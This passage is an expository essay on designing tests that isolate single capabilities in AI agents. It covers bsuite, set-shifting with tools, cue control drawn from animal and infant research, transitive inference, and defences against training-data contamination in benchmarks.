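"Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning" includes a memory test in which the agent sees one of two signals at the start and has to give the matching response at the end. In between, it sees only a clock. The delay ranges from 1 to 100 steps. Two agents with no mechanism for memory, DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, learned nothing once the delay exceeded one step. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to 30 steps and then dropped abruptly to chance. Osband and colleagues traced the cutoff to the training method, which looked back only 30 steps.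 Testing at a single delay would not have revealed this cause, since the agent would simply have passed at 20 steps or failed at 50.

The cutoff also suggests that the test measures more than memory. The agent has to learn from a reward at the end that the signal at the beginning mattered, and a longer delay makes it harder both to learn this and to remember the signal. A companion test keeps the delay fixed and increases the number of signals, so researchers can at least tell whether an agent struggles with long delays or with large amounts of information.

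Another test, "deep sea", targets exploration. The agent starts at the top left of a square grid, and at each step it drops one row and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, but an agent that moves right every time earns a large reward at the bottom. On a grid with N rows, random moves find the reward with probability 1/2^N, which is about one in a thousand for 10 rows and one in a million for 20. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so the agent can't succeed by repeating one action. Of the agents tested, only Bootstrapped DQN, which was built to explore efficiently, performed well on large grids.

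### Double dissociation

Bootstrapped DQN explored well but could not remember, and the recurrent agent showed the opposite pattern. Neuropsychologists look for this kind of result, called a double dissociation, in patients with brain damage. Bootstrapped DQN's results alone could mean only that the memory test was harder than the exploration test. But the recurrent agent did better on the memory test, so the two tests must depend on at least partly different abilities.

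This doesn't identify those abilities. The recurrent agent typically did worse than the other two on everything except memory, so it may have failed at deep sea because it was a weak learner in general. Two agents with equal scores on the basic tasks would make a cleaner comparison.

A single dissociation, in which a change affects one ability but not another, is easier to find than a double dissociation. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) tested the model Qwen3.5-27B on planning problems while giving it increasing amounts of evidence. On one type of problem, its accuracy fell from 55% to 37% with partial evidence and rose to 70% with complete evidence. On three other types, real evidence made no detectable difference compared with filler. This suggests two separate planning abilities, but a double dissociation would also need an aid that improved only the second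 ability, and adding a memory to the agent improved both.

*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) proposes taking a model known to lack some component, predicting from that gap which kinds of human behaviour the model will match, and checking the predictions against a large set of clinical data. The method is most powerful when the model lacks something specific. Test designers can use a simpler version of this idea by running an agent that has no memory on a memory test before trusting the test. If the agent passes, the test contains a shortcut. DQN served as the agent without memory in bsuite.

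### After bsuite

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) includes a report comparing three agents on bsuite, a set of experiments by Osband and colleagues. The agents share the same network architecture, so differences in architecture can't explain differences in their scores.

In *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025) later examined whether tasks commonly used to test memory require it. In one popular set of tasks, an agent controls a simulated body with either the positions or the velocities of its joints hidden. More often than not, a recurrent agent with this partial information beat a memoryless agent that was given both. The recurrent network evidently helped for some reason other than filling in the missing information, since the memoryless agent already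 had it. A high score on these tasks is therefore poor evidence of memory.

Tao and colleagues address this by requiring that a task be "memory improvable", meaning that an agent given the missing information must outscore one without it, with other factors roughly equal. In their version of Battleship, for example, one agent learns only whether its last shot hit, while another gets a chart of all its past shots. The gap between their scores shows how much a good memory could add. The chart serves the same purpose as the transparent screens. In POBAX, the benchmark they built on this principle, three learning methods with memory all scored between the agent with less information and the one with more.

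Surveys often classify environments by the capability they appear to need. In *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted environments from about 2,000 papers under eight headings, including "Planning & Search" and "Memory & Retrieval". People labelled the 200 or so most influential papers, and the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 labelled the other 1,983. The researchers then inspected a 5% sample.

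Such labels help trace what a field has worked on, but they don't establish what a score measures. The taxonomy lists WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on realistic websites, under planning, and WebShop, where they shop online, under memory. Poor planning or poor memory could cause an agent to fail at either one. The taxonomy also lists the ARC puzzles under "Deduction & Inference", although it has a separate heading for induction and the same table describes the puzzles as inductive reasoning. To justify a "memory" label, researchers would have to give agents the information they forgot and show that their scores rise. For a "planning" label, they could run the same test but supply the plan.

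### A set-shifting test for agents with tools

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a person sorts cards by a rule they must infer from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning. Psychologists use the test to measure set-shifting, the ability to abandon a habit that has stopped working. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapted the test for language-model agents that use tools.

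The agent acts as an office assistant. On each of 90 turns, a user asks it to arrange a meeting, and the agent can look for a free slot with any of 15 tools in three groups, A, B and C. The tools take the same inputs and do the same job, but only one group works at a time. Calls to the others return only a failure message. Group A works for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. The experimenter then saves the session and continues it in three branches: A works again, C works for the first time, or B keeps working as a no-shift control. Each branch splits again after turn 65, which makes nine endpoints per run.

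Saving the session gives the three branches exactly the same history up to the split. To avoid giving the answer away, Ye also used neutral descriptions, scanned the prompts for revealing words and varied the tool order between runs.

Four models completed 16 runs each. A turn counted as complete if the agent called at least one working slot-finding tool, used the required supporting tools and avoided actions the user hadn't requested, such as sending an email. The table gives the percentage of turns completed after the first split:

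| Model | B still works (control) | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |

The no-shift control shows how much of a model's failure rate is due to the shift. Gemini failed 61% of turns after the shift to C, but it also failed 20% with no shift, so the shift accounts for only about two thirds of its failures. The shift to C raised GPT-5.5's failure rate by just 11 percentage points.

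But completing the turn doesn't prove that an agent has shifted. GPT-5.5 often called the working group together with one or both of the others, and an agent that always called all three would complete its turns without noticing any change. Ye's main measure uses the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group, multiplied across successive shifts. GPT-5.5 scores poorly on this measure, even though calling several groups may be sensible when tools are unreliable. Neither turn completion nor this measure captures set-shifting on its own, and Ye recommends reporting them separately.

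An agent must also form a habit before a test can show whether it clings to it. Just before the first split, DeepSeek was relying mainly on B in 12 of its 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When C replaced B in those runs, almost all their failed turns involved going back to B, the classic error on the card-sorting test. MiMo had settled on B in only two runs, so most of its failures show trouble finding a reliable tool in the first place.

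The task may have made the models look more rigid than they are, because its time-zone tool returned times they could use for the meeting. In a DeepSeek run that Ye reproduces, the slot-finding tools all failed, so the agent took a meeting time from the time-zone tool and drafted the email. MiMo also noticed times from that tool. An agent that already has a usable time has less reason to keep looking for a working tool. Removing the times from the time-zone tool's output would show how much this mattered.

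Ye also tested a prompt that told agents to reuse whatever had just worked and to change groups after a failure. On the main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek from 0.38 to 0.74, while MiMo and Gemini barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently shift but didn't by default, so their default performance understated their competence. In a smaller trial with these two models, an explicit message that a tool was temporarily unavailable made almost no difference. Ye suggests that responses to the prompt track general capability, but four models are too few to establish that. The broad patterns recurred in a smaller experiment with three of the models and a different harness.

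### Isolation against realism

A common objection to this approach is that no task uses only one skill. *Reason to Play* (2026), which compared models with people's brain activity during video games, acknowledges that every game required several abilities at once. So when a model matched the brain data well, the researchers could not tell which ability was responsible.

Matched conditions can isolate a skill even if the task also requires other things. Both versions of the two-screen task require vision, steering and some interest in the reward, but they can still isolate memory if they differ only in their memory demands. Keeping the difference that narrow is hard in practice, as the persuasion game shows.

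Another approach is to accept tasks that mix capabilities and measure the demand for each. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) starts from 18 capabilities and uses two language models to rate how much of each a test item demands. A statistical model can then infer an agent's profile from its results. The researchers dropped two capabilities, one covering attention and inhibitory control and the other prospective memory, because the raters did not agree reliably, and they ended up with eight dimensions. This approach can use more natural tasks than an isolated test, but it depends on the ratings, and a rater can easily miss a demand that a control condition would expose.

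A more technical objection is that subtracting or dividing scores assumes that the parts of a task don't affect one another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a clear case where they do. To isolate execution, the ability to carry out a plan, they gave the model the plan and all the necessary knowledge, including a list pairing common words with numbers. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total.

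If a model were 99% accurate on each turn and its errors were independent, it would have about an even chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Its per-turn accuracy must have declined, either because the conversation was getting longer or because earlier mistakes led to new ones.

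To test the two explanations, the experimenters wrote artificial histories with different error rates. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even after a history with no errors, and it fell further as the error rate rose, so both explanations were partly right. Earlier mistakes did not affect reasoning models.

Sinha and colleagues' result is evidence against assuming the factors are independent, but it also shows that experimenters can test for interactions by varying one factor while holding the other fixed. The version of the two-screen task with obstacles is such a test. If dividing gives a different answer on the hard route, the designer should report that the agent's memory depends on how demanding the steering is, rather than average the two answers.

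The hardest objection to answer seems to be that tests of isolated skills may not predict what an agent does in richer settings. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks replace open-ended problems with ones that have fixed solutions, and that developers then build systems to suit those simpler problems. Such a system might differ from a truly capable one only under conditions that the benchmark never creates. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) provides some indirect support. AI agents scored about as well as people on many standard psychological tasks, but a classifier could distinguish the two by how they did the tasks. Two subjects with equal scores in the laboratory could therefore behave differently elsewhere.

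Osband and colleagues compare bsuite to the unit tests that programmers run on small parts of a program, and they didn't mean it to replace large, realistic challenges. If a team tries to improve an agent's exploration and its score on a complex game stays the same, either the exploration didn't improve or something else was holding the agent back. An isolated test can help to settle which quickly, and in 2019 running one agent through the whole suite cost under $6. This supports using isolated tests for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they predict success in complex tasks. Researchers would have to establish that by comparing agents' scores on both.

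Researchers can also isolate a skill inside a rich environment. POBAX includes a version of the survival game Crafter that hides the agent's inventory, so the agent has to remember what it is carrying. The rest of the game is unchanged, and the comparison is with an agent that can see its inventory. A company could similarly test an office agent's planning by giving it real assignments with and without a written plan. If the plan raises the agent's success rate from 50% to 80%, better planning would probably help, but if the rate stays at 50%, the company should look for the problem elsewhere.

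## Removing cues that give the answer away

Matched conditions isolate a skill only if the agent can't succeed without it. In the two-screen task, an agent has to remember which opaque screen a reward rolled behind, so designers need to check beforehand for cues that let it succeed without remembering. For example, if the reward goes left on 80% of trials, an agent that always turns left will succeed on 80% of them.

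### Breaking the correlations

The procedure begins with a list of everything that might correlate with the correct response. For a simulated environment, the list might include the position, size and colour of objects, the order of the trials, and how often each object has led to a reward. For tests that use text, the list also includes wording. For agents that work with software, it includes file and task names, because a folder named "reward_left" would give the answer away.

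Some cues are easy to hold constant. If both screens have the same size and colour, neither property can reveal where the reward is. The reward's position has to vary, so designers *counterbalance* it by making each value of the cue go with the correct response equally often. In this case, the reward would go left on exactly half the trials. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* describes a similar precaution in experiments that show pairs of pictures and balance how often each picture appears on each side of the screen.

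Randomising is simpler than counterbalancing, but it removes a correlation only on average. If a coin toss decides the side on each of 20 trials, about one test in nine will have the reward on the same side at least 14 times, and an agent that always chose that side would score 70% or more. Counterbalancing prevents this but can create other patterns. The sequence left, right, left, right is balanced, but an agent that alternates can get every trial right. Balancing the totals and shuffling the order is usually best.

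Cues can also give the answer away in combination. Suppose the reward goes left on half the trials and the floor is grey on half the trials, but the reward always goes left when the floor is grey and right when it is white. An agent can then find the reward every time by learning which side goes with each floor colour, even though always choosing the same side would succeed only half the time. To rule this out, the designer also has to balance the combinations of cues, and even six cues with two values each have 64 combinations.

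The number of different items also matters. Rane and colleagues describe an experiment in which pigeons had to choose the item that matched a sample. With a set of 24 items, the birds memorised individual associations, but with sets of up to 768 they switched to the general matching rule. An agent trained on a handful of layouts may likewise memorise them instead of learning a general rule.

Wording is probably the hardest cue to remove for a language model, because a prompt has to contain some words. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), which tests models for deception, asks them to draw conclusions from stated facts and rules, and uses made-up names so that the models can't rely on what they already know. *CheeseBench* (2026) goes further by giving language models tasks modelled on laboratory tests for rodents, with no task-specific instructions and only a numerical reward as feedback.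 This removes any hints in the instructions, but it adds an auxiliary demand, because the model also has to discover what the task is.

### Simple agents that should fail

Once the correlations seem to be gone, the designer can check by running agents that lack the target skill, as bsuite did with its memoryless agents. Four kinds are cheap enough to run on almost any test:

- A random agent picks its actions by chance. Its score is the true chance level, which is hard to work out on paper when an agent takes many steps. A high score suggests that the environment is too small or allows too many attempts. The developers of ARC-AGI-3 check their games against random play.
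- A do-nothing agent takes no action or submits an empty answer. If it passes, the scoring rule accepts the starting state as a success, as has happened with published benchmarks.
- A fixed-rule agent follows one cue, for example by always going left, choosing the larger object or repeating whatever last earned a reward. A pass shows that this particular cue still predicts the answer.
- An input-removed agent is a capable agent that doesn't receive the information the skill requires. In the two-screen task, the designer could black out the frames in which the reward rolls out of sight. If the agent still does better than chance, something else in its input must be revealing the location.

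Testing a fixed-rule agent can expose only cues that the designer thought of. Removing the input can expose an unexpected cue but doesn't identify it, so the designer then has to remove other parts of the input, one at a time, until the score drops to chance. With two options and 200 trials, an agent that is guessing will usually score between 43% and 57%, so a score of 55% is consistent with guessing, while 65% suggests that a cue remains.

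Another useful check is to train a small statistical model to predict the correct response from the listed cues alone, then test it on new trials. This can detect predictive combinations of cues, such as floor colour and side, that one-cue rules would miss.

### Number without area

Number is difficult to test in isolation because a display with more objects usually has more of something else as well. When Brannon and Terrace tested whether macaque monkeys could judge the number of items in a display, the monkeys could have compared the total area that the items covered instead. As Rane and colleagues recount, equalising the total area removed that cue but introduced another, because the display with more items now had smaller ones. The experimenters then varied the item sizes irregularly so that size no longer indicated number. They used seven sets of displays in total, each designed to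 prevent a different way of succeeding without judging number.

Two displays with different numbers of items can match in total area or in average item area, but not both, because total area equals the number of items multiplied by their average area. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* recommends controlling one property at a time in separate displays and checking that the subject responds to number in all of them.

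The following table shows what some simple rules would score if the task were to choose the display with more dots:

| Rule | All dots the same size | Same total area | More dots but less total area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the larger total area | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Choose the smaller dots | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the larger total area, or the smaller dots if the areas are equal | 100% | 100% | 0% |
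| Choose the larger number | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An agent following the rule in the third row would pass both obvious control sets without using number. A control set where the cue points to the wrong answer is therefore more informative than one where the cue is absent.

This affects what we can conclude from real data. In *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*, monkeys judging number were right 78% of the time when total area did not vary with number, and 88% when the area of individual dots did not. The study rightly concludes that area can't have been their only basis for choosing. But a monkey that used total area on some trials and dot size on others could have done well in both conditions. Earlier studies with other controls make that unlikely, and a set like the one in the third column would test for it directly.

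Reporting each set separately also helps. In *Quantity discrimination in newly hatched zebrafish suggests hardwired numerical abilities*, larvae chose between two bars and four. The fish showed a 66% preference for the larger group when the experimenters matched the density of the bars, 69% when they matched total area, and 58% when they matched the overall extent of the group. The preference was statistically significant in every case, so none of these cues alone explains it. Extent may have contributed, but with about 30 fish per condition, the lower figure could easily be noise.

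Changing the task can prevent many cues from giving the answer away. In *Basic Math in Monkeys and College Students*, subjects saw two sets of dots and had to choose the display that showed their sum. The dots in each choice covered either 1,000 or 10,000 pixels, and for every number, each area was equally likely to be right or wrong. The human participants also saw each sum equally often as the right and the wrong choice, so consistently preferring large areas, small dots or large numbers would not have helped them.

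### Helpers and hinderers

Researchers spent 17 years testing one finding about infants' social judgments and the cues that might explain it. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants aged six and ten months a puppet show about a climber, a wooden shape with plastic eyes that tried and failed to get up a hill. In some scenes a helper pushed the climber to the top, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either the helper or the hinderer, most chose the helper.

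The experimenters had anticipated one rival explanation, that infants simply like upward movement. They repeated the scenes with an eyeless block that never moved by itself and so had no goal to help or hinder. Infants then chose the upward pusher no more often than the downward pusher.

However, the climber also bounced when it reached the top. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed this in the published videos and suspected that infants were choosing whichever character they associated with the bouncing. They made their own version of the show and varied where the climber bounced, with 16 ten-month-olds in each condition:

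| Where the climber bounced | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|
| At the top, after help | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, after hindrance | 4 of 16 |
| In both places | 8 of 16 |

The infants chose the character associated with the bounce. Their parents closed their eyes during the choice, and the person holding out the characters did not know which was which, so the infants could not have been taking cues from an adult's face, as the horse Clever Hans did.

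The new show changed more than the bounce, though. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, pointed out that the original climber's eyes were fixed on the top of the hill, whereas Scarf's climber had loose pupils that often rolled downhill. Scarf's climber also moved at a steady speed, without appearing to struggle, and went part of the way up by itself between pushes. Infants may not have realised that it wanted to reach the top, in which case they would not have seen the other characters as helping or hindering it.

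Hamlin first showed infants both sets of videos. The climber bounced at the top in both, but 20 of 24 infants chose the helper after the original videos, compared with 9 of 24 after Scarf's. New videos then separated the bounce from the gaze. When the climber looked uphill and did not bounce, 19 of 25 infants chose the helper, and when it bounced without a fixed gaze, 12 of 25 did. In these experiments bouncing was neither necessary nor sufficient for the preference. (The version without the bounce also left out the climber's tumble after the hinderer pushed it down, so it removed two events, not one.)

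Other laboratories then failed to reproduce the result that had seemed to restore support for the original claim. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, had detailed advice from Hamlin on the procedure, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. According to Mitchell's essay, a 2024 replication with many more infants across 37 laboratories also found no significant preference. The question isn't entirely settled, because *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* did find a preference, using a different scene with a ball and measuring where infants looked instead of what they reached for.

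Both sides had designed sensible controls, but they were disputing the cause of an effect that may be small or may depend on details of the procedure. Testing another 100 infants is slow and expensive, but rerunning an AI agent is usually cheap, so researchers who test agents can check that a result is repeatable before they argue about what produced it.

### Why B against D is the informative test

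Research on transitive inference shows that reward history can also give the answer away. In a test with only three items, a child has heard A described only as longer and C only as shorter, so the child can compare A with C correctly by repeating those labels.

A series of five items makes this harder. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes how children aged four to six learned about coloured rods of different lengths in four pairs: A and B, B and C, C and D, D and E. Animal experiments use the same four pairs and reward the animal for choosing the earlier letter. Choosing A is always rewarded and choosing E never is, but choosing B, C or D is rewarded in one pair and not in the other.

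The subject then faces six new pairs, five of which include A or E. An agent that just picks the item rewarded more often in training gets those five right and guesses on the sixth, B against D, for an average of 92%. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* therefore treats B against D as the crucial pair. The other pairs are still worth including as a check on training. The fish study *In the absence of extensive initial training, cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus fail* tested A against E as well as B against D, and an animal that gets A against E wrong has probably not remembered what it learned.

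Even B and D can end up with different reward rates, because the rates depend on what the subject chooses. Suppose each training pair appears 100 times, and an animal chooses correctly 95 times on each of the two easy pairs at the ends and 80 times on each of the two in the middle. It chooses B 85 times and earns 80 rewards, a rate of 94%. It chooses D 115 times and earns 95 rewards, or 83%. An animal that picked the item with the higher reward rate would prefer B without inferring anything.

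Some experimenters have used extra rewards to favour the wrong item. *Mutations in neuroligin-3 in male mice impact behavioral flexibility* cites an experiment in which animals got extra training on D against E, to make D more attractive, but still chose B over D. Jensen, Alkan and colleagues (2017), in *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training*, used a series from A to G and began with a block of trials on F and G alone, so that F had earned many rewards before the other items appeared. Monkeys still learned the whole order, and came to expect that new items would beat F. People were briefly biased towards F and then corrected themselves. Simple reward history does not easily explain these results, but it better explains those from other species. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, the bees' choices followed the strength of their learned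 associations with the stimuli.

Rane and colleagues followed the same logic in the version of their test that taught GPT-4o an order through feedback, where it scored 40%. They used seven words and tested only new pairs from the middle five. Including the end words would have given 15 new pairs, and an agent that only tracked rewards would have scored 80% on them. GPT-4o learned each training pair within three to five trials, so it had no trouble using the feedback on pairs it had already seen.

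Their versions with stated premises are also a good way to measure a cue's influence. If GPT-4o answered from general knowledge on 15% of trials and matched its 92% accuracy with random strings on the rest, it would score 78% with the animals in reverse order, which is the actual result. The same assumption predicts 93% for the true order, a little below the actual 97%, so the account is rough, but it suggests that the cue affected a minority of answers.

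With language models, testers can write the record of past trials into the prompt themselves, so they can ensure that B and D have appeared, won and lost equally often.

### Altered stories about beliefs

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want, have a similar problem with wording. In one standard story, Sam finds a bag labeled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn. She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. A model can get this right by understanding Sam's situation, or by following the rule that people in such stories believe the label.

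Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes that reversed the correct answer. In one version the bag was transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed it held chocolate. This was good evidence that the model's success on the original story had depended on a shortcut. But GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so its failures don't show how current models would do.

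A model might also fail the altered story because it missed that people can see through a transparent bag, even though it followed Sam's beliefs well enough. Adding a sentence in which Sam looks at the popcorn would test this. The alteration also introduces a new cue, so a model could pass if it had learned to answer "popcorn" whenever the word "transparent" appeared. The designer could detect this with an opaque bag that has transparent handles, for which the correct answer is "chocolate" again.

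### When a designer may stop

Researchers can always think of one more cue. As Hamlin notes, some developmental psychologists reject every rich interpretation for that reason, but no experiment could satisfy them.

It is reasonable to stop when the simple agents fail on every set of items, the real agent succeeds on sets where the cues conflict, and any remaining shortcut would need a separate rule for each set. Someone who still objects should name a specific cue and predict a result that differs from what the target skill would produce. Scarf and colleagues did this when they predicted that infants would choose the hinderer if the climber bounced at the bottom, which nobody who believed in the infants' social judgment would have expected.

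Each further control also takes more trials and may add a demand or a cue, as the equal-area displays did. Another control is easier to justify if a company plans to rely on the skill than if researchers are choosing which of two prototypes to develop. Designers who stop early can still make a weaker claim. Rane and colleagues suggest the term "functional theory of mind" for a model that passes the behavioural tests when adequate controls and evidence about the mechanism are still missing.

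Designers also have trouble spotting their own oversights. Scarf's group found the bounce because Hamlin's group had published its videos, and Hamlin could later test infants on Scarf's videos because those had been published too. A benchmark designer can invite such scrutiny by releasing the environment and a sample of items, and by paying outsiders to build the simplest agent that passes. Releasing every item would make the search more thorough, but the items could then end up in the next model's training data.

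## Keeping memorised material out of the test

A test with no telltale cues can still fail if the subject remembers the answers. Rane and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Bodily, Katz and Wright in which pigeons memorised the answers when the set had 24 pictures, but followed the rule of choosing the matching picture when the set had up to 768.

In *Abstract-concept learning of difference in pigeons*, Daniel, Wright and Katz (2015) repeated the procedure but rewarded birds for choosing the picture that did not match. Four pigeons began with three cartoon pictures, and the experimenters then doubled the set eight times, using the same birds throughout. Before each doubling, they mixed in some trials with pictures the birds had never seen.

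The birds had to reach 85% accuracy on the training pictures at every stage. On new pictures, they scored 53%, about chance, after training with three pictures, and 88% after training with 768. Their accuracy on new pictures was not reliably above chance until the training set reached 192 pictures. With 384 or more, it equalled their accuracy on the training pictures, as it had in the matching study. The training scores were therefore high whether the birds were memorising or following the rule, and only testing them on new pictures showed which they were doing.

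This suggests using enough items to make memorising harder than learning the rule, and always testing on items the subject hasn't seen. With AI, a large number of items alone gives little protection against memorising. A set of 768 pictures allows 589,056 pairings, which is probably too many for a pigeon to memorise but a small amount of training data for a large model.

The variety of test items also matters. All four birds had previously learned to judge whether two photographs were the same or different, and could do so with new photographs. They still started at chance when the pictures were cartoons and the response was slightly different. Similarly, an AI agent that copes with new items of one kind may fail with another kind.

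Set size may not fully explain the pigeons' change of strategy. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* points out that pigeons tend to fear new things, so new pictures can lower their accuracy even if they know the rule. *Sameness May Be a Natural Concept That Does Not Require Learning* describes a way to avoid this problem. Experimenters trained 15 pigeons with colours, then swapped in a familiar colour that had never appeared with that sample. The results suggested that the birds had been looking for the match all along, even without a large training set.

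Daniel's birds also saw 96 new pictures in every round of testing, so they may have gradually got used to novelty. They had far more practice by the end, too. A comparison group with the same number of trials and tests, but only three training pictures throughout, would show how much the size of the training set contributed.

### Four ways past training can replace a skill

AI researchers use the word contamination for the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. Past training can also help a model in less direct ways:

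- **Exact items:** the model has seen the question, perhaps with its answer. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, thought this likely for story puzzles from a published psychology test.
- **Near relatives:** the model has seen similar questions and adapts their answers. Mitchell's essay calls this "approximate retrieval", a term from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati.
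- **Dense synthetic practice:** developers generate thousands of artificial tasks of the same type and train the model on them.
- **Familiarity with the format:** the model knows how the test lays out its items and what an answer usually looks like, even if the particular item is unlike anything it has seen.

Whether practice is a problem depends on what the test is meant to measure. A company that wants an agent to process invoices can sensibly train it on thousands of them and fairly test it on new ones. But the same kind of preparation undermines a benchmark of how well an agent works out unfamiliar rules, because the score may reflect a real but narrower skill that the agent acquired through practice.

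### What the defences can and cannot do

The most common defence is a held-out set, meaning test items that designers keep from developers and out of training data, though some agent benchmarks don't have one. A held-out set prevents models from memorising the exact items only while those items stay secret. Secrecy is difficult because testing a commercial model usually means sending the items to the company's servers. ARC-AGI-2, a 2025 set of grid puzzles, therefore has two hidden sets of 120 tasks each. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one as semi-private, because commercial systems have received its tasks, and the other as fully private.

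If a model does much better on public items than on hidden ones of equal difficulty, it has probably memorised some of the public ones. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model could have the skill or could have trained on so many similar tasks that the hidden ones are familiar.

Designers can also write new items after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. This rules out exact copies in the training data without keeping the items secret. However, a new item may still be a light reworking of an old one, and developers may train the model further after the stated cutoff. The items are also no longer new to later models that train on them. A benchmark that keeps replacing its items has to show that each new set is as hard as the last, so that scores can be compared across sets.

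Procedural generation uses a program to produce new items on demand. Webb, Holyoak and Lu did this in a 2023 study with a puzzle they had invented, the digit matrix, a three-by-three grid in which the digits follow rules, such as increasing along each row, and the solver fills in the blank. GPT-3 outperformed people on these puzzles. In their 2024 paper, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, they argued that materials this specific could not plausibly have been on the internet before the 2023 study.

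That is a good argument against memorised items, but it leaves other kinds of familiarity open. The puzzles follow the pattern of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test, and the blank was always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to random positions, and in a separate version replaced the digits with symbols:

| | Original digits | Blank moved | Symbols instead of digits |
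|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

The models evidently relied on the layout much more than on the digits, though the symbol version left out puzzles with rising or falling numbers because symbols have no natural order. GPT-4 could locate the blank in all nine positions of a simple example, so it probably hadn't misread the grid. It may have been more familiar with patterns where the missing piece is at the end. But GPT-4 also had to give the answer alone, and a model that writes from left to right may need intermediate steps to fill a gap in the middle. Letting the model write out those steps would help separate the effect of familiarity with the format from that of this auxiliary demand.

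Another weakness of a generator is that developers who obtain it, or write a similar one, can train on its output. A program that combines only a few rules can produce a million different items, many of which pose the same problem.

Renamed and counterfactual versions of a problem keep its structure but change its names or facts. Renaming the characters in a puzzle about Alice and Bob will detect a model that has memorised only the text, but not one that has memorised the solution in a more general form. Changing the facts is a stricter test because the memorised answer becomes wrong, but it can also make the problem harder for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

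The remaining defence is to draw the hidden items from a different distribution than the public ones. If the public levels of a game involve keys and doors, the hidden levels might involve magnets. This is the only defence that deals directly with dense synthetic practice, because developers don't know what to practise. The drawback is that an agent can fail for reasons unrelated to the target skill, such as not recognising a magnet. Designers can reduce this ambiguity by including intermediate levels. An agent might score 90% on levels like the public ones, 80% when only the appearance changes and 30% when the rules change. Designers could then attribute most of the drop to the rule change, which they couldn't do from a single hidden score of 30%.

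### Analogies in altered alphabets

The best-known debate about counterfactual items concerns letter puzzles such as abc changing to abd. Webb and colleagues' 2023 study found that GPT-3 usually did better than college students. In reply, Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) put a shuffled alphabet in the prompt and asked for analogies based on its order. In some puzzles, the letters also moved two places instead of one.

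Lewis and Mitchell then reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, with seven alphabets at each level, and also made alphabets out of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 35% for GPT-3.5 and 45% for GPT-4. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models got worse, especially with symbols.

The contrast was smaller on harder puzzles. When a puzzle added one complication, such as reversing the order of the letters, people averaged 36% accuracy and GPT-4 averaged 27%. Shuffled letters still affected people less than the models, but people's accuracy dropped substantially when these puzzles used symbols.

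Webb and colleagues had blamed the models' failures on counting, so they gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code. It then did about as well as people on Hodel and West's puzzles. It used the code only to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. This supports the counting explanation, because the code didn't supply the analogy.

However, the two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than their ability to count. The version without code had to give only its answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning too, so some of the improvement may have come from writing out the steps. A third condition, with written reasoning but no code, would have shown how much. The researchers also asked the version with code again when it declined to answer, and tested it on only 120 puzzles, compared with 600 for the version without code.

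Lewis and Mitchell ran their own control, asking the models which letter came before or after a given one in the altered alphabet. Accuracy was generally high, which counts against the idea that the models couldn't use the new alphabets at all. However, with 95% accuracy per lookup and independent errors, a model would still fail about 30% of puzzles that need seven lookups, even if it understood the analogy perfectly.

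These models are now several generations old. The results from newer ones are mixed, and they depend on whether the model can reason at length before answering:

- *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) used Greek letters and symbols. Children and adults transferred what they could do with ordinary letters, but the language models did not.
- *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) tested the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on matrix puzzles with longer rules and a wider range of values. They coped much better than earlier models, though they wrote about a hundred times as much text.
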